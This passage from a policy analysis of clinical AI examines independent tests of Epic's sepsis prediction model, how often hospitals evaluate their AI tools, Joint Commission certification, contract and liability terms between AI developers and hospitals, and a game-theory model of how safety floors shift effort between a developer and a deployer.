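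Researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared the model's scores with later diagnoses for 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

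The Epic sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that staff who reassessed patients at every alert would have assessed 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis within four hours.

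Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined a correct prediction. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after the clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the team's leaders, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question, because clinicians sometimes miss sepsis and the model had learned to predict the cases they recognised.

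Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. It also said customers could see the model's full formula. The threshold objection is weak because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms only by missing even more cases than the two-thirds the model already missed.

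Epic had a better argument about benefit. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers cited this number as evidence that the model added little, since it was only 7% of sepsis cases, while Epic cited it as 183 people whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, or about 38 for each of these patients. If each assessment took ten minutes, staff would spend a little over six hours to find one overlooked case of a disease that often kills, which some hospitals might accept.

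The first section left open whether this was a mismatch or a shared defect, and later evidence points to both. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, a flaw present in every copy. But the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

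Epic could have found the flaw in the model's inputs and definition with one test, on data it already had, of the predictions the model made before treatment. Customers could have found it too, and some may have tested the model privately, but the first independent test was published about three years after the model's release.

### Version 2 and its evaluations

The 2021 result concerns a model that Epic has since replaced. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that work on the new version began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and that customers received it in August 2022. The study therefore did not prompt the rewrite, though it may have influenced it. Epic switched to the Sepsis-3 definition and a more flexible type of model, which each hospital can train on its own records.

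Four large health systems then tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the results below. The third column shows the score at which the model caught 60% of cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
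| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and its AUROCs were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The differences in thresholds between sites are the best argument for local testing. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory's staff far more false alarms. The thresholds differed partly because each health system had trained its own copy, so a score of 20 did not mean the same thing everywhere.

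Laboratory speed also mattered. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Counting them all as missed would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%, although doctors may already have recognised many of them. A rural hospital with a slow laboratory could have an even larger share of these cases, and it could find out by timing its blood counts.

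Small hospitals may not be able to train their own copy, so the results for the standard version, without local training, matter to them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested this version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the locally trained versions. This suggests that the standard version can rank patients well, although the comparison is across different hospitals.

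Tuttle and colleagues also show that measured performance depends heavily on how predictions are counted. The 0.86 is based on each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset. When they judged every prediction separately, as a nurse on the ward would experience them, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for single predictions over the same eight hours. The size of the drop therefore depends on the hospital or on details of the analysis, and a small hospital would need a statistician to tell which.

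Hospitals benefit from better software only if they install it. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, three years after version 2 was released, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Even a good accuracy result does not show that patients benefit. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose doctors received alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. A before-and-after study of the model's first version also found fewer deaths, but Dutta and colleagues warn that the study relied on billing codes and may have picked up milder cases once staff were looking for sepsis. An inaccurate tool might still help if it reminds busy staff to look for the condition.

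### Which hospitals test their tools

*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of 2,425 US hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to a health system or had built their own models. The researchers thought hospitals that built their own models tested more because building and testing a model take similar skills.

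The 61% and 44% appear to refer only to hospitals that tested most or all of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same survey and its 2024 successor, separates these hospitals from those that tested only some or a few. The figures therefore probably don't mean that about four in ten hospitals did no accuracy testing, as people often assume.

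| Hospitals that evaluated | Any of their models, 2023 | Most or all, 2023 | Any of their models, 2024 | Most or all, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after deployment | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Most hospitals that use predictive AI test at least some of their models, and more of them now test most of their models. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among members of multi-hospital systems, but it did not rise among independent hospitals, where it was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Only 31% of independent hospitals tested most of their models for bias, half the rate of system members. Critical access hospitals had higher rates than independent ones, at 59% for accuracy and 47% for bias.

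The gap between the two kinds of small hospital may be due to the survey's wording. The question covered evaluations with data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes if its parent organisation had tested the model on patients in the city. That test would be useful, but it could miss a broken data feed at the rural site.

Other features of the survey probably make the rates look too high. About half of hospitals responded, one person answered for each, and nobody checked the answers or specified how thorough an evaluation had to be. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy. The three kinds of evaluation tend to occur together. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models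 did all three for most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none of the three for that many.

In the first section's invented example, site checks would catch about 40% of failures at the 76% completion rate reported by hospitals that belong to a system, and about 22% at the 41% rate reported by independent hospitals. The upstream check would catch 48%. The site-check estimates are generous, because an accuracy test reveals little about misuse and the reported rates cover testing of "most" models, not all.

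A rural hospital that cannot test an AI tool on its own data may find few published results from similar hospitals. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) found only 26 relevant studies in 15 years of research, 14 of which involved predictive models. Half of the 26 mentioned a lack of data or analytic resources as a limitation, and few examined tools in actual use.

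### The cost of a local test

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons a hospital might not test thoroughly, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive and a belief that testing isn't required.

An audit of two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, or about 58 hours a model, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that US hospitals with AI had an average of 9.4 different uses for it in 2025. If each use involved one tool, auditing every tool once a year would take an average hospital about 540 hours, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job. A hospital without experienced data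 scientists like Stanford's would take longer or have to hire someone. A developer that updates its product every quarter would also release two or three new versions before an audit as long as Stanford's ended.

Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), of Duke University, cite a much larger figure in *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, their group's 2017 estimate of nearly $220,000 to implement one model at one institution. This covers far more than testing, so it is a poor guide to the price of a validation study. But they trace much of the difficulty of implementation to heavily customised record systems, and a hospital has to sort out the same data before it can test anything. A record supplier that had already mapped the data for its own model could make the test much cheaper.

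These costs are for tools whose scores can be checked against a clear outcome. Generative AI is harder to test this way. Later entries in the record don't show whether an AI scribe's note was right, so someone has to read the notes. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier.

### Can hospitals validate AI at all?

Youssef and colleagues argued in 2023 that recurring local validation should replace the usual one-off test at an outside hospital. Results from another hospital or an earlier year cannot establish how well a tool works locally now. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that tested four leading models on 1.83 million records spanning two and a half years and found a gradual decline in performance, most noticeable after one year. A routine check at the University of Pennsylvania found that a model for predicting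 deaths among cancer patients had become seven percentage points worse during the pandemic. According to KFF Health News, the study's lead author said the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to talk with patients about their wishes.

Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, told an agency panel that he did not believe "a single health system" in the United States could validate an algorithm in clinical use.

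Califf's claim, taken literally, was wrong, because Mass General Brigham and the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study measured discrimination, thresholds and alert burden on their own patients, with results precise enough to act on. Hospitals tested version 2 even though it is more complex than version 1, and an editorial on the 2021 Michigan study, reported by Fierce Healthcare, had warned that more complex models might put local validation out of reach. They could test it because they could compare its scores with outcomes without understanding how it produced them.

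But Califf's doubt is more convincing if validation means showing that a tool in daily use makes patients better off. None of these studies was designed to measure that. Live alerts also change which patients get antibiotics and blood cultures, and doctors' orders for those are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a tool could appear more accurate because staff followed its advice. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change after the switch to version 2. They could not run both versions silently because the hospitals already relied on the alerts.

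The hospitals that disproved Califf's literal claim were large health systems, most of them academic, so they are a poor guide to what an independent hospital with 20 cases could do. Youssef and colleagues are right that such a hospital needs to know how the tool performs on its own patients, but it cannot find this out alone, as Califf argues.

### The Joint Commission's certification

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, has tried to set expectations that hospitals of every size can meet. Its first attempt was guidance written with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and companies. According to the summary in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, hospitals should set up a governance structure with suitable expertise, obtain validation and bias results from vendors, test tools on local data, and keep monitoring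 them, with more frequent checks for tools closer to patient care.

Palmieri and colleagues expect that many hospitals will be unable to do this testing, since nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Hospitals don't have to follow the guidance to be accredited, but a court could use it to judge whether a hospital took reasonable care, so a small hospital could be held liable for not doing work it cannot do. Palmieri and colleagues also ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. When a hospital assesses a doctor's competence, it relies on a state licensing agency having already done much of the checking. They would like a similar arrangement for AI, perhaps through shared assurance laboratories.

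The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification, which two of its executives explained to Healthcare Dive. An applicant needs a formal governance structure, protection for patient data, a register of its AI products and changes to them, ways to identify risks such as bias, ongoing monitoring, and role-specific training. The applicant decides which products matter enough to go through this process, and one executive said that a CT scanner probably should but the laundry's washing machine should not.

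Small hospitals must meet the same principles as large ones but can choose how. The Joint Commission considered specifying who should sit on the governance body but dropped the idea because in some hospitals the chief operating officer also does building maintenance. This is sensible, since a rule requiring seven specialists would exclude those hospitals. But the flexibility makes the certificate less informative, because one certified hospital might measure a tool's sensitivity on thousands of patients while another reviews the vendor's report once a year.

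The Joint Commission could keep the flexible rules on committees and be more specific about tests. Every applicant could run a new risk score for a few weeks without showing it to staff, count the alerts and missing inputs, and record whether anyone had measured the tool's sensitivity at a comparable hospital. These checks don't require many cases or a data scientist, and they would expose an unworkable threshold or a broken data feed before staff began to rely on the tool.

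## Contracts between developers and deployers

A hospital that cannot measure a tool's sensitivity can refuse to buy the tool unless the developer measures it. A contract can add duties that device law and the AI Act leave out, and it can cover products that no regulator reviews, such as many ambient scribes, but it cannot cancel legal duties. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that the parties can divide tasks, information rights and liability as they like, but the facts and the Act determine which of them counts as the provider.

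### What a contract can compel

Developers often disclose little when customers merely ask. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 fact sheets in which vendors answered 23 standard questions about AI systems for US local governments. In 21 of them, the vendor gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a performance measure. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the data.

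The fact sheets were voluntary and often public, and vendors were wary of competitors and lawsuits. A contract can require the same information and keep it confidential. It can also require several other things, though each leaves the hospital some work.

| Term | What the developer has to do | What the hospital still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Supply accuracy figures, including for each main patient group | Judge whether the test hospitals were similar to its own |
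| Notice of changes | Announce each new version before release | Decide whether to test again |
| Audit rights | Open its records to an inspector | Find and usually pay the inspector |
| Performance threshold | Meet a stated figure or let the hospital leave | Show that the tool missed the figure |
| Incident sharing | Pass on faults that other customers report | Read the reports and act on them |
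| Warranty | Promise, for example, that the product matches its documentation | Show that it does not |
| Indemnity | Pay certain claims made against the hospital | Show that a claim is of the kind covered |

*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds rights to pause the tool and, where feasible, return to an earlier version. These rights would help a hospital whose data feed breaks after an update. The UK's National Commission also wants contracts to state both sides' risk controls, according to HTN.

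Having these terms in a contract doesn't reveal failures. In the first section's formula, a right to leave makes a hospital more likely to act on a bad result, but someone has to produce that result first. Contracts also do little about misuse. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, concludes that contractual control reduces uncertainty about the product but cannot replace the clinician's check of each note.

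### A promise of 80% sensitivity

Suppose the developer of the deterioration tool promises a sensitivity of at least 80%, and the small hospital may cancel the contract if the tool falls short. The contract must define a case, for example as any adult inpatient who needs intensive care, including those transferred to another hospital. It must also set the alert threshold, the minimum warning time and the period over which the hospital counts cases.

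For each case, the hospital needs to record when staff decided the patient needed intensive care, every score from the previous day, the software version, and any missing or late inputs. Without the record of inputs, the developer could blame a low score on the hospital's slow laboratory. If the developer stores the scores, the contract has to give the hospital access to them.

After a year the hospital has 24 cases, and the tool flagged 18 of them, or 75%. The developer could reasonably blame bad luck, because a tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would flag fewer than 20 of 24 cases, and so appear to miss its target, in about 54% of years. The contract could instead treat only 15 or fewer flagged cases as a breach. A tool with 80% sensitivity would then fail in about 4% of years, but one with 65% sensitivity would pass more than half the time.

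The developer could also argue that the count leaves out patients whom the tool helped keep out of intensive care. For example, 30 patients might be heading for intensive care. The tool flags 24 of them, and staff treat six of those early enough to keep them off the unit. That leaves 24 cases, of which the tool flagged 18. The measured sensitivity is 75%, even though the tool flagged 80% of the original 30, as the developer promised. A silent trial before launch would avoid this problem, but a small hospital would need a long one.

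Now suppose the hospital can prove a breach after the tool missed a patient whose claim costs £500,000. The hospital pays £30,000 a year for the tool, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. Even if the hospital also proves that the missed alert caused the injury, it recovers only £30,000, and the hospital or its insurer pays the other £470,000. National Law Review describes "supercaps", which multiply the ordinary cap for certain kinds of harm. A supercap of five times the annual fees would raise the recovery to £150,000, before legal costs.

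The right to cancel is probably more useful to this hospital than the right to damages, because the hospital can cancel without waiting for an injury or proving what caused one.

### What AI vendors promise

The most widely quoted figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that sells contract certification. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with those for online software in general.

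| Term | AI contracts | Online software contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the vendor use data for more than delivering the service | 92% | 63% |

Law Journal Newsletters (2025) published the same warranty figures in April 2025, so the data are at least a year and a half old. Mack does not give the number of AI contracts or the usual size of the caps, and TermScout benefits if customers worry about unfair terms. Most software companies cap their liability too, so the caps are not very distinctive. The warranties differ more. A developer that does not promise that its product matches its documentation can publish a sensitivity of 80% without being bound by it.

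These figures cannot show how many developers promise notice of model changes or access to test results. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves AI-specific clauses out of its ratings because there is no settled market practice to compare them with.

Consumer terms are easier to study because companies publish them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the November 2025 terms of six generative AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat. None gave any assurance of accuracy or performance, and all six allowed the company to change the service without notice. Mistral, which runs Le Chat, prohibited customers from reporting a serious incident to an authority unless AI law required it, which could keep regulators from learning about failures.

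Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, reviewed 14 documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that the companies generally gave users rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over outputs, but not if they had disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

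A hospital that negotiates an enterprise contract may get much better terms than these. But a personnel officer who scores CVs with a consumer chatbot has no such contract, and the chatbot's developer can change the model between one applicant and the next.

### Why small deployers get worse terms

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes a buyer's market in which many developers compete for health systems' contracts and access to their patient data. That should help a large health system, which can offer a new company plenty of both. The small hospital can offer little data and only £30,000 a year. If the tool came with its patient record system, the hospital may also have no practical alternative.

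Legal advice takes up a larger share of the fee on a small contract. A lawyer who spends 20 hours on the hospital's contract at £250 an hour costs £5,000, or a sixth of the yearly fee. The same work on a £1 million contract would cost 0.5% of the fee. The developer also reasonably objects to individual terms, because with 400 customers it could have to keep 400 different sets of promises. So it offers a standard form written by its own lawyers.

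Medical Economics (2026) reports that many medical practices sign AI agreements without clear answers about what happens if the tool contributes to an error. Buyers may ask about data handling rather than accuracy. In *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice*, doctors who wanted advice on vendors' contracts asked mostly who owned the data, where the vendor would store it and who could see it.

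A deployer's size does not guarantee it a good contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) describes a city that had trouble reaching its vendor and then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

### Model clauses and public purchasing rules

The AI Act directly regulates one kind of contract, the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers. According to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the Act gives little further detail about the information or assistance that suppliers must provide. Article 25(4) also lets the EU's AI Office recommend voluntary model terms (myctrl.tools, *Article 25.4*). The agreement may help the provider build a better tool, but it gives the hospital no rights.

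For public bodies that buy AI, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offer a ready-made annex. Any public buyer can copy them, although they are a working document and not the Commission's official position. Under these clauses, the supplier has to:

- test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance and, if the buyer asks, in the buyer's own environment
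- hand over technical documentation and instructions, and keep them up to date
- keep the logs it controls and hand them over when the contract ends
- correct the system if it stops meeting the requirements
- cooperate with an audit once a year and after any substantial modification.

If an audit finds defects and the supplier does not fix them within a reasonable time set by the buyer, the supplier is automatically in default.

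The test in the buyer's environment is the most useful of these for a small hospital, because the developer has to do the work. The audit right is less useful because the hospital has to pay the auditor and, unless the audit reveals a breach, pay the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs. A hospital with one personnel officer is unlikely to use this right.

The clauses also leave the buyer to answer the hardest question, which is how accurate the system must be. The annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. A small hospital could write "80% sensitivity" there and run into all the problems of the worked example, or ask for a level no developer can meet. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail. The indemnity covers infringements of intellectual property, data protection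 and similar rights, but not injuries from a wrong score. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that general terms on acceptance, payment and liability have to come from the main contract.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and criticises the official commentary for giving buyers little help with applying the clauses. This matters most to buyers without lawyers, who most need model clauses.

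The US federal government has more bargaining power than any hospital. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). According to JD Supra, the memo directs agencies to include contract terms that let them regularly monitor a system's performance and risks. It also encourages agencies to require contractors to monitor their own systems and fix unacceptable behaviour, which is the part a small deployer would most want to copy.

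Even the federal government has met resistance to its AI contract terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, drafted an AI clause that would have overridden AI companies' commercial terms wherever the two conflicted (Jenner & Block, *AI for GSA Contractors*). The agency proposed a revised version in June, after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls substantial pushback from industry. PilieroMazza reports that the revision applies only where a language model processes government data, though it sets more detailed duties in those cases. The revision mainly protects data, so it would do little to reveal an inaccurate tool.

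### Who pays when a tool contributes to harm

In England, a patient harmed after the deterioration tool missed her decline would most likely claim against the hospital. NHS Resolution, which runs the NHS's indemnity schemes, says in its 2026 guidance that claims are far more likely against the treating organisation than against an AI developer. Its schemes cover negligence in clinical care that involves AI. The manufacturer may be liable under product liability law, but that law may not cover harm that emerges years later.

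Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that NHS trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care, so a trust remains responsible even if it relies on someone else, such as the developer, to do part of the work. Under the Bolam test, which still applies, a clinician is generally not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way.

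NHS Resolution therefore advises organisations to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree a clear route for recovering money after a claim. It warns that hospitals that accept the risk themselves may take on additional liability. It also recommends recording which tools and versions were in use at any time. The hospital in the worked example would need the same record to prove a breach of the sensitivity promise.

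Mello and Guha reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software. Claimants had to show how and why the software made an error, and they struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect. FDA clearance can also block injury claims in state courts for certain devices.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* shows how a contract can affect a patient who never signed it. A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as normal. His doctors followed the result, and he died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave doctors the final decision and the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law.

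Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output, and hospitals for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) similarly recommends dividing liability by cause. This seems fair, since each party pays for what it can control, but the parties often disagree about the cause. When the first Epic sepsis model performed badly at Michigan, Epic blamed the hospital's threshold and lack of tuning. Under an indemnity split by cause, who paid would have depended on the outcome of that dispute. Developers can also narrow the indemnity. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes contracts that exclude claims over the tool's outputs or limit cover to its intended use.

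### Does liability make developers careful?

A developer that has to pay for injuries has a reason to look for shared defects before it sells a product. Making the hospital liable may encourage better training and closer attention to data feeds, but it cannot get those defects fixed.

The strength of the incentive depends on how often the developer expects to pay. Suppose a shared defect would injure 20 patients at a cost of £200,000 each, and the first section's £400,000 upstream check would certainly find it. The check would prevent £4 million of harm, but if the developer expected to pay for only one injury in 20, its bill would be £200,000 and liability alone would not justify the check. Liability would justify it only if the developer expected to pay for more than one injury in ten, or more than two in three if all the claims came through hospitals whose contracts capped each one at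 £30,000.

Developers may be more cautious than this calculation implies, because a lawsuit also loses them customers and damages their reputation. Mello and Guha's sample of court decisions omits cases that the parties settled, so it cannot show how often developers pay. Some claims against developers do survive. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim over a drug-management product whose confusing interface led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not.

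Liability can also discourage disclosure. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk was one reason vendors were reluctant to share information. A developer that writes down a known weakness helps its customers avoid harm, but also gives anyone suing it evidence that most claimants lack.

US legislators have proposed strengthening legal claims against developers. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over design defects, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*. A design defect claim would presumably still require someone to identify the defect. A warranty claim is simpler because the customer only has to show that the product missed a promised figure, not why.

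Mack suggests tying warranties to specific measures, with remedies such as retraining the model or a credit against the fee. For a small hospital, the measures should need only a few weeks of data to check. The developer of the deterioration tool could report the number of alerts and the share of scores with missing inputs each month, and reduce the fee automatically whenever either exceeded an agreed level. The hospital would not need a lawyer to collect the credit, and the developer would have a reason to fix a broken data feed before any patient was harmed.

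## How a duty on one party changes the other's effort

In the first section's invented example, the two checks were separate, so the developer tested just as thoroughly whether or not hospitals did. But a developer may test less if it knows every customer must test its product, and a hospital may look less closely at a tool that a regulator has approved. A duty on one party can therefore improve safety less than it seems to, or even reduce it.

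### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the party who could have prevented an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that if bargaining cost nothing, the people involved would agree in advance that whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply should do so. Bargaining is usually too expensive, so a court should make that party pay for the harm.

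This works well for many shared defects, since one repair by the developer usually costs far less than separate workarounds at hundreds of hospitals. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that changing a general-purpose model once, so that it is less able to reproduce sensitive training data, is more reliable than requiring every company that builds on it to add overlapping safeguards. When nurses treat a low score as an all-clear, the hospital can probably prevent the mistake more cheaply than the developer can.

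But Schäfer and Schönenberger apply the principle only where one party could prevent the accident alone. To deal with late blood results, the developer has to make the tool warn that a score rests on old results, and the hospital has to teach nurses how to respond to the warning. Neither step is much use without the other, so comparing their costs doesn't settle who should act.

Splitting the loss in fixed proportions doesn't solve this either. Suppose the developer always pays half of any harm. A precaution that costs it £60,000 and prevents £100,000 of harm saves it only £50,000, so the developer has no financial reason to take the precaution. The hospital pays the other half, so it has the same problem with its own precautions.

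A negligence rule can do better by giving both parties a reason to take care. A developer that meets the court's standard of care pays nothing, so it has a strong reason to do so, and the hospital then bears the remaining loss. But the court has to choose the right standard, because a developer will meet a low one and go no further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that current rules often expose the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

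### A developer and a deployer who share revenue

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study how safety rules change each party's effort. In the game, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a second organisation, called the deployer here, adapts it for a particular field. The deployer could be a company like the product developer in the first section, or an organisation that improves what it buys, such as a large hospital that trains Epic's sepsis model on its own records.

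In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to b0, and the deployer then raises it to b1. The finished product earns revenue of r × b1, of which the developer gets a share d. Their profits are:

developer's profit = d × r × b1 − c0 × b0²

deployer's profit = (1 − d) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

The costs c0 and c1 determine how expensive safety is for each party. Effort is squared, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either party or both.

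The deployer moves last. With no floor, it adds (1 − d) × r ÷ 2c1, the point where a little more safety would cost as much as it earns. With a floor F, its best response is:

b1 = the larger of F and b0 + (1 − d) × r ÷ 2c1

It drops out if this would lose it money, which happens when b0 is less than F − √((1 − d) × r × F ÷ c1).

The developer anticipates this response and compares two options. It can choose b0 = d × r ÷ 2c0, which is best if the deployer will add its usual amount. Or it can do just enough to meet its own floor and keep the deployer from dropping out. It picks the more profitable option, or leaves the market if neither is profitable.

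The table gives the results when c0, c1 and r are all 1 and the two parties share revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer's safety level (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.38 on the deployer | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| Floor of 1 on the deployer | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
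| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the deployer | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Why a weak rule can reduce safety

With no rule, a developer that did nothing would earn 0.125, because the deployer would stop at a safety level of 0.25. A required minimum of 0.38 forces the deployer to go further, so the idle developer gets half of 0.38, or 0.19. That is slightly more than the 0.1875 it earned by working, so the developer stops working. The deployer then does about 50% more work for a quarter of its former profit, and the product is less safe than before.

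Only some floors have this effect. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep working and the floor changes nothing. A floor of 0.5 or above cannot reduce safety, because it is at least as high as the level the two would have reached without it. The harmful range widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows, from 0.475 to 0.5 at a 10% share to about 0.29 to 0.5 at a 90% share. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these cost formulas, some floor on the deployer will reduce safety whenever both parties get part of the revenue.

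The damage to safety can be small, however. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two parties bargain over how to split revenue before they start work. In their example, with a safety floor of 0.49 on the deployer, joint profit is highest when the developer gets 88% of the revenue. Safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the deployer's profit falls to zero.

A high minimum requirement on the deployer alone produces a safe product, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the deployer in business. A real deployer left with no profit might give up at the first unexpected cost.

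With strong floors on both the developer and the deployer, each does half the work and earns more than with no rule. Promises alone would not achieve this. Once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the deployer would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise, but 0.3125 by raising safety by only another 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earns with no rule, so it would not take the risk. A legal floor makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

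The same formulas give a more reassuring result for a floor on the developer alone, which raises safety. The deployer still adds 0.25, because the value of its improvement doesn't depend on what the developer has done. However, the developer pays for the increase in safety and would leave the market if its floor were above about 0.68.

### When the hospital can only buy

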